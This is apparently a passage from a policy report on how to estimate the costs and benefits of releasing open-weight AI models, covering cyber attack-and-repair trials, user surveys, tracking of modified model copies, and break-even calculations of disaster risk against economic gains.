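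Identifying the model used in an attack still wouldn't show that its release caused the attack. Suppose investigators trace 200 attacks to GLM-5.3, and 140 of them would have succeeded with a closed model or older tools. Only the other 60 belong in h, the harm from extra misuse. To estimate the share that belongs in h, researchers would have to combine tracing with a before-and-after comparison.

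### Giving attackers and defenders the same tool

Unlike a study of a public release, a trial can control who has the model. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI systems the same flaws to exploit and to repair. They used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 for attack and 0.32 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair.

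A model can look better suited to defense simply because it is bad at attacking. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 repaired similar numbers of 209 published flaws (175 and 178), but GPT-5.3-Codex exploited only 161 of them, while GPT-5.5 exploited 201. A repair can also look better than it is, because another exploit may still work after the original one stops working. This happened in 92 of 524 test periods during the defenders' work.

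Heldt and colleagues tested AI systems working alone on software chosen by experts, so the scores don't show how much a model would help human teams. In a trial with people, researchers could randomly assign both attackers and defenders to work with or without the model, on copies of the same company network, and estimate the change in the share of networks that attackers break into. The figures below are invented.

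| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without the model** | 30% | 15% |
| **Attackers with the model** | 60% | 35% |

With these results, publishing the weights would raise the break-in rate from 30% to 35%, while giving the model only to defenders would halve it. A trial that included only attackers would have shown a rise to 60% and made publication look far worse than it was.

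The main weakness of a trial is that the volunteers have time to defend their network, which many hospitals don't. Real attackers can also look for the worst-defended target, while those in the trial have to attack the one assigned to them.

### Surveys of users and tracking of copies

Surveys could improve the estimate of b, the monthly benefit of sharing. Researchers would ask a random sample of users what they would do without open models and how much money would make up for the loss. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 users would switch to a closed service at an extra cost of $20 a month, and the other 100 have no substitute and would each lose $400 a month. The average loss would be $58 a month, and more than two thirds of the total would fall on those 100 users.

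Researchers could survey users of open models about what they would do without them. The result would depend on a small group that includes clinics without an internet connection, which are also the least likely to answer an online survey. People are also poor at predicting what they would do. Researchers could check the answers by paying some users to give up open models for a month, although this would not measure any long-term effect on closed models' prices.

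Researchers could estimate how far misuse could spread by tracking modified copies of a model. Casper and colleagues describe two methods, watermarks and heritage inference. Watermarks are hidden patterns or behaviours that developers build into a model's weights, while heritage inference compares two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other. With these methods, researchers could measure how soon someone publishes a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests and how many people download it.

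Both methods are immature. Compressing, fine-tuning or merging a model can make current watermarks undetectable, and mapping every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such methods in the technical reports of ten popular language models from 2025.

Tracking's main weakness is that it misses private copies, and a download doesn't show what someone did with the model. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models as an indirect sign of what happens on private machines. But people who misuse a monitored service may be more careless than those who take the trouble to run their own model, so the two groups could have quite different aims.

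### Break-even analysis

These studies would give results in different units. A survey measures savings in dollars, a trial counts break-ins, and a biological study might estimate a change in the chance of a pandemic. Adding them up requires putting a dollar value on each. At $10 million per life, a saving of $1 billion is worth 100 lives, and at $1 million per life it is worth 1,000. The savings also go mainly to businesses that use the model, while the people harmed may be patients who have never heard of it.

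A more elaborate model doesn't remove such choices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four release policies, but the user must still supply inputs such as the social cost of a catastrophe. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was the best policy for 7.7% of input combinations when the 13 uncertain inputs varied over narrow ranges, and for 32.3% when they varied over wide ranges. The ranges are illustrative, so neither percentage is the probability that this policy is best.

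Break-even analysis needs less information. Dividing the gain from sharing by the cost of a disaster gives the added chance of disaster that would cancel the gain. For the invented language model, that was 0.09% a month. Using real estimates, Nagle and Yue put the amount open models save their users at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. Those models would cancel that saving if they raised the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.035 to 0.123 percentage points a year. The break-even point would be higher if the benefits to privacy and research were counted, and lower if ordinary misuse were.

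The break-even point also shows whether more research on the risk is worth funding. If experts' estimates of the added risk range from 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points, they are all below the break-even point, and better estimates are unlikely to change the decision. If they range from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the break-even point falls inside the range, and better estimates could change the decision.

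The main weakness of this calculation is that it depends on how much harm the disaster is assumed to do. If the assumed harm is ten times larger, the break-even point is ten times smaller, and people who consider human extinction infinitely bad will get a break-even point of zero for any artifact. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they can analyse marginal risk. Setting that limit would be a political choice, which researchers can inform but can't make.

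The same reasoning works for unknowns other than the chance of a disaster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives the probability that defenders who get a model early will have protection in place before attackers find an equivalent and before the public release:

**P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find an equivalent, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working, and a longer one would hardly help. The chance can exceed 50% only if μ is greater than λ, however long the head start lasts.

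Nobody has measured either rate well. Developers could start by measuring μ at their next limited release, recording when each defender got the model and when the resulting fixes reached users.
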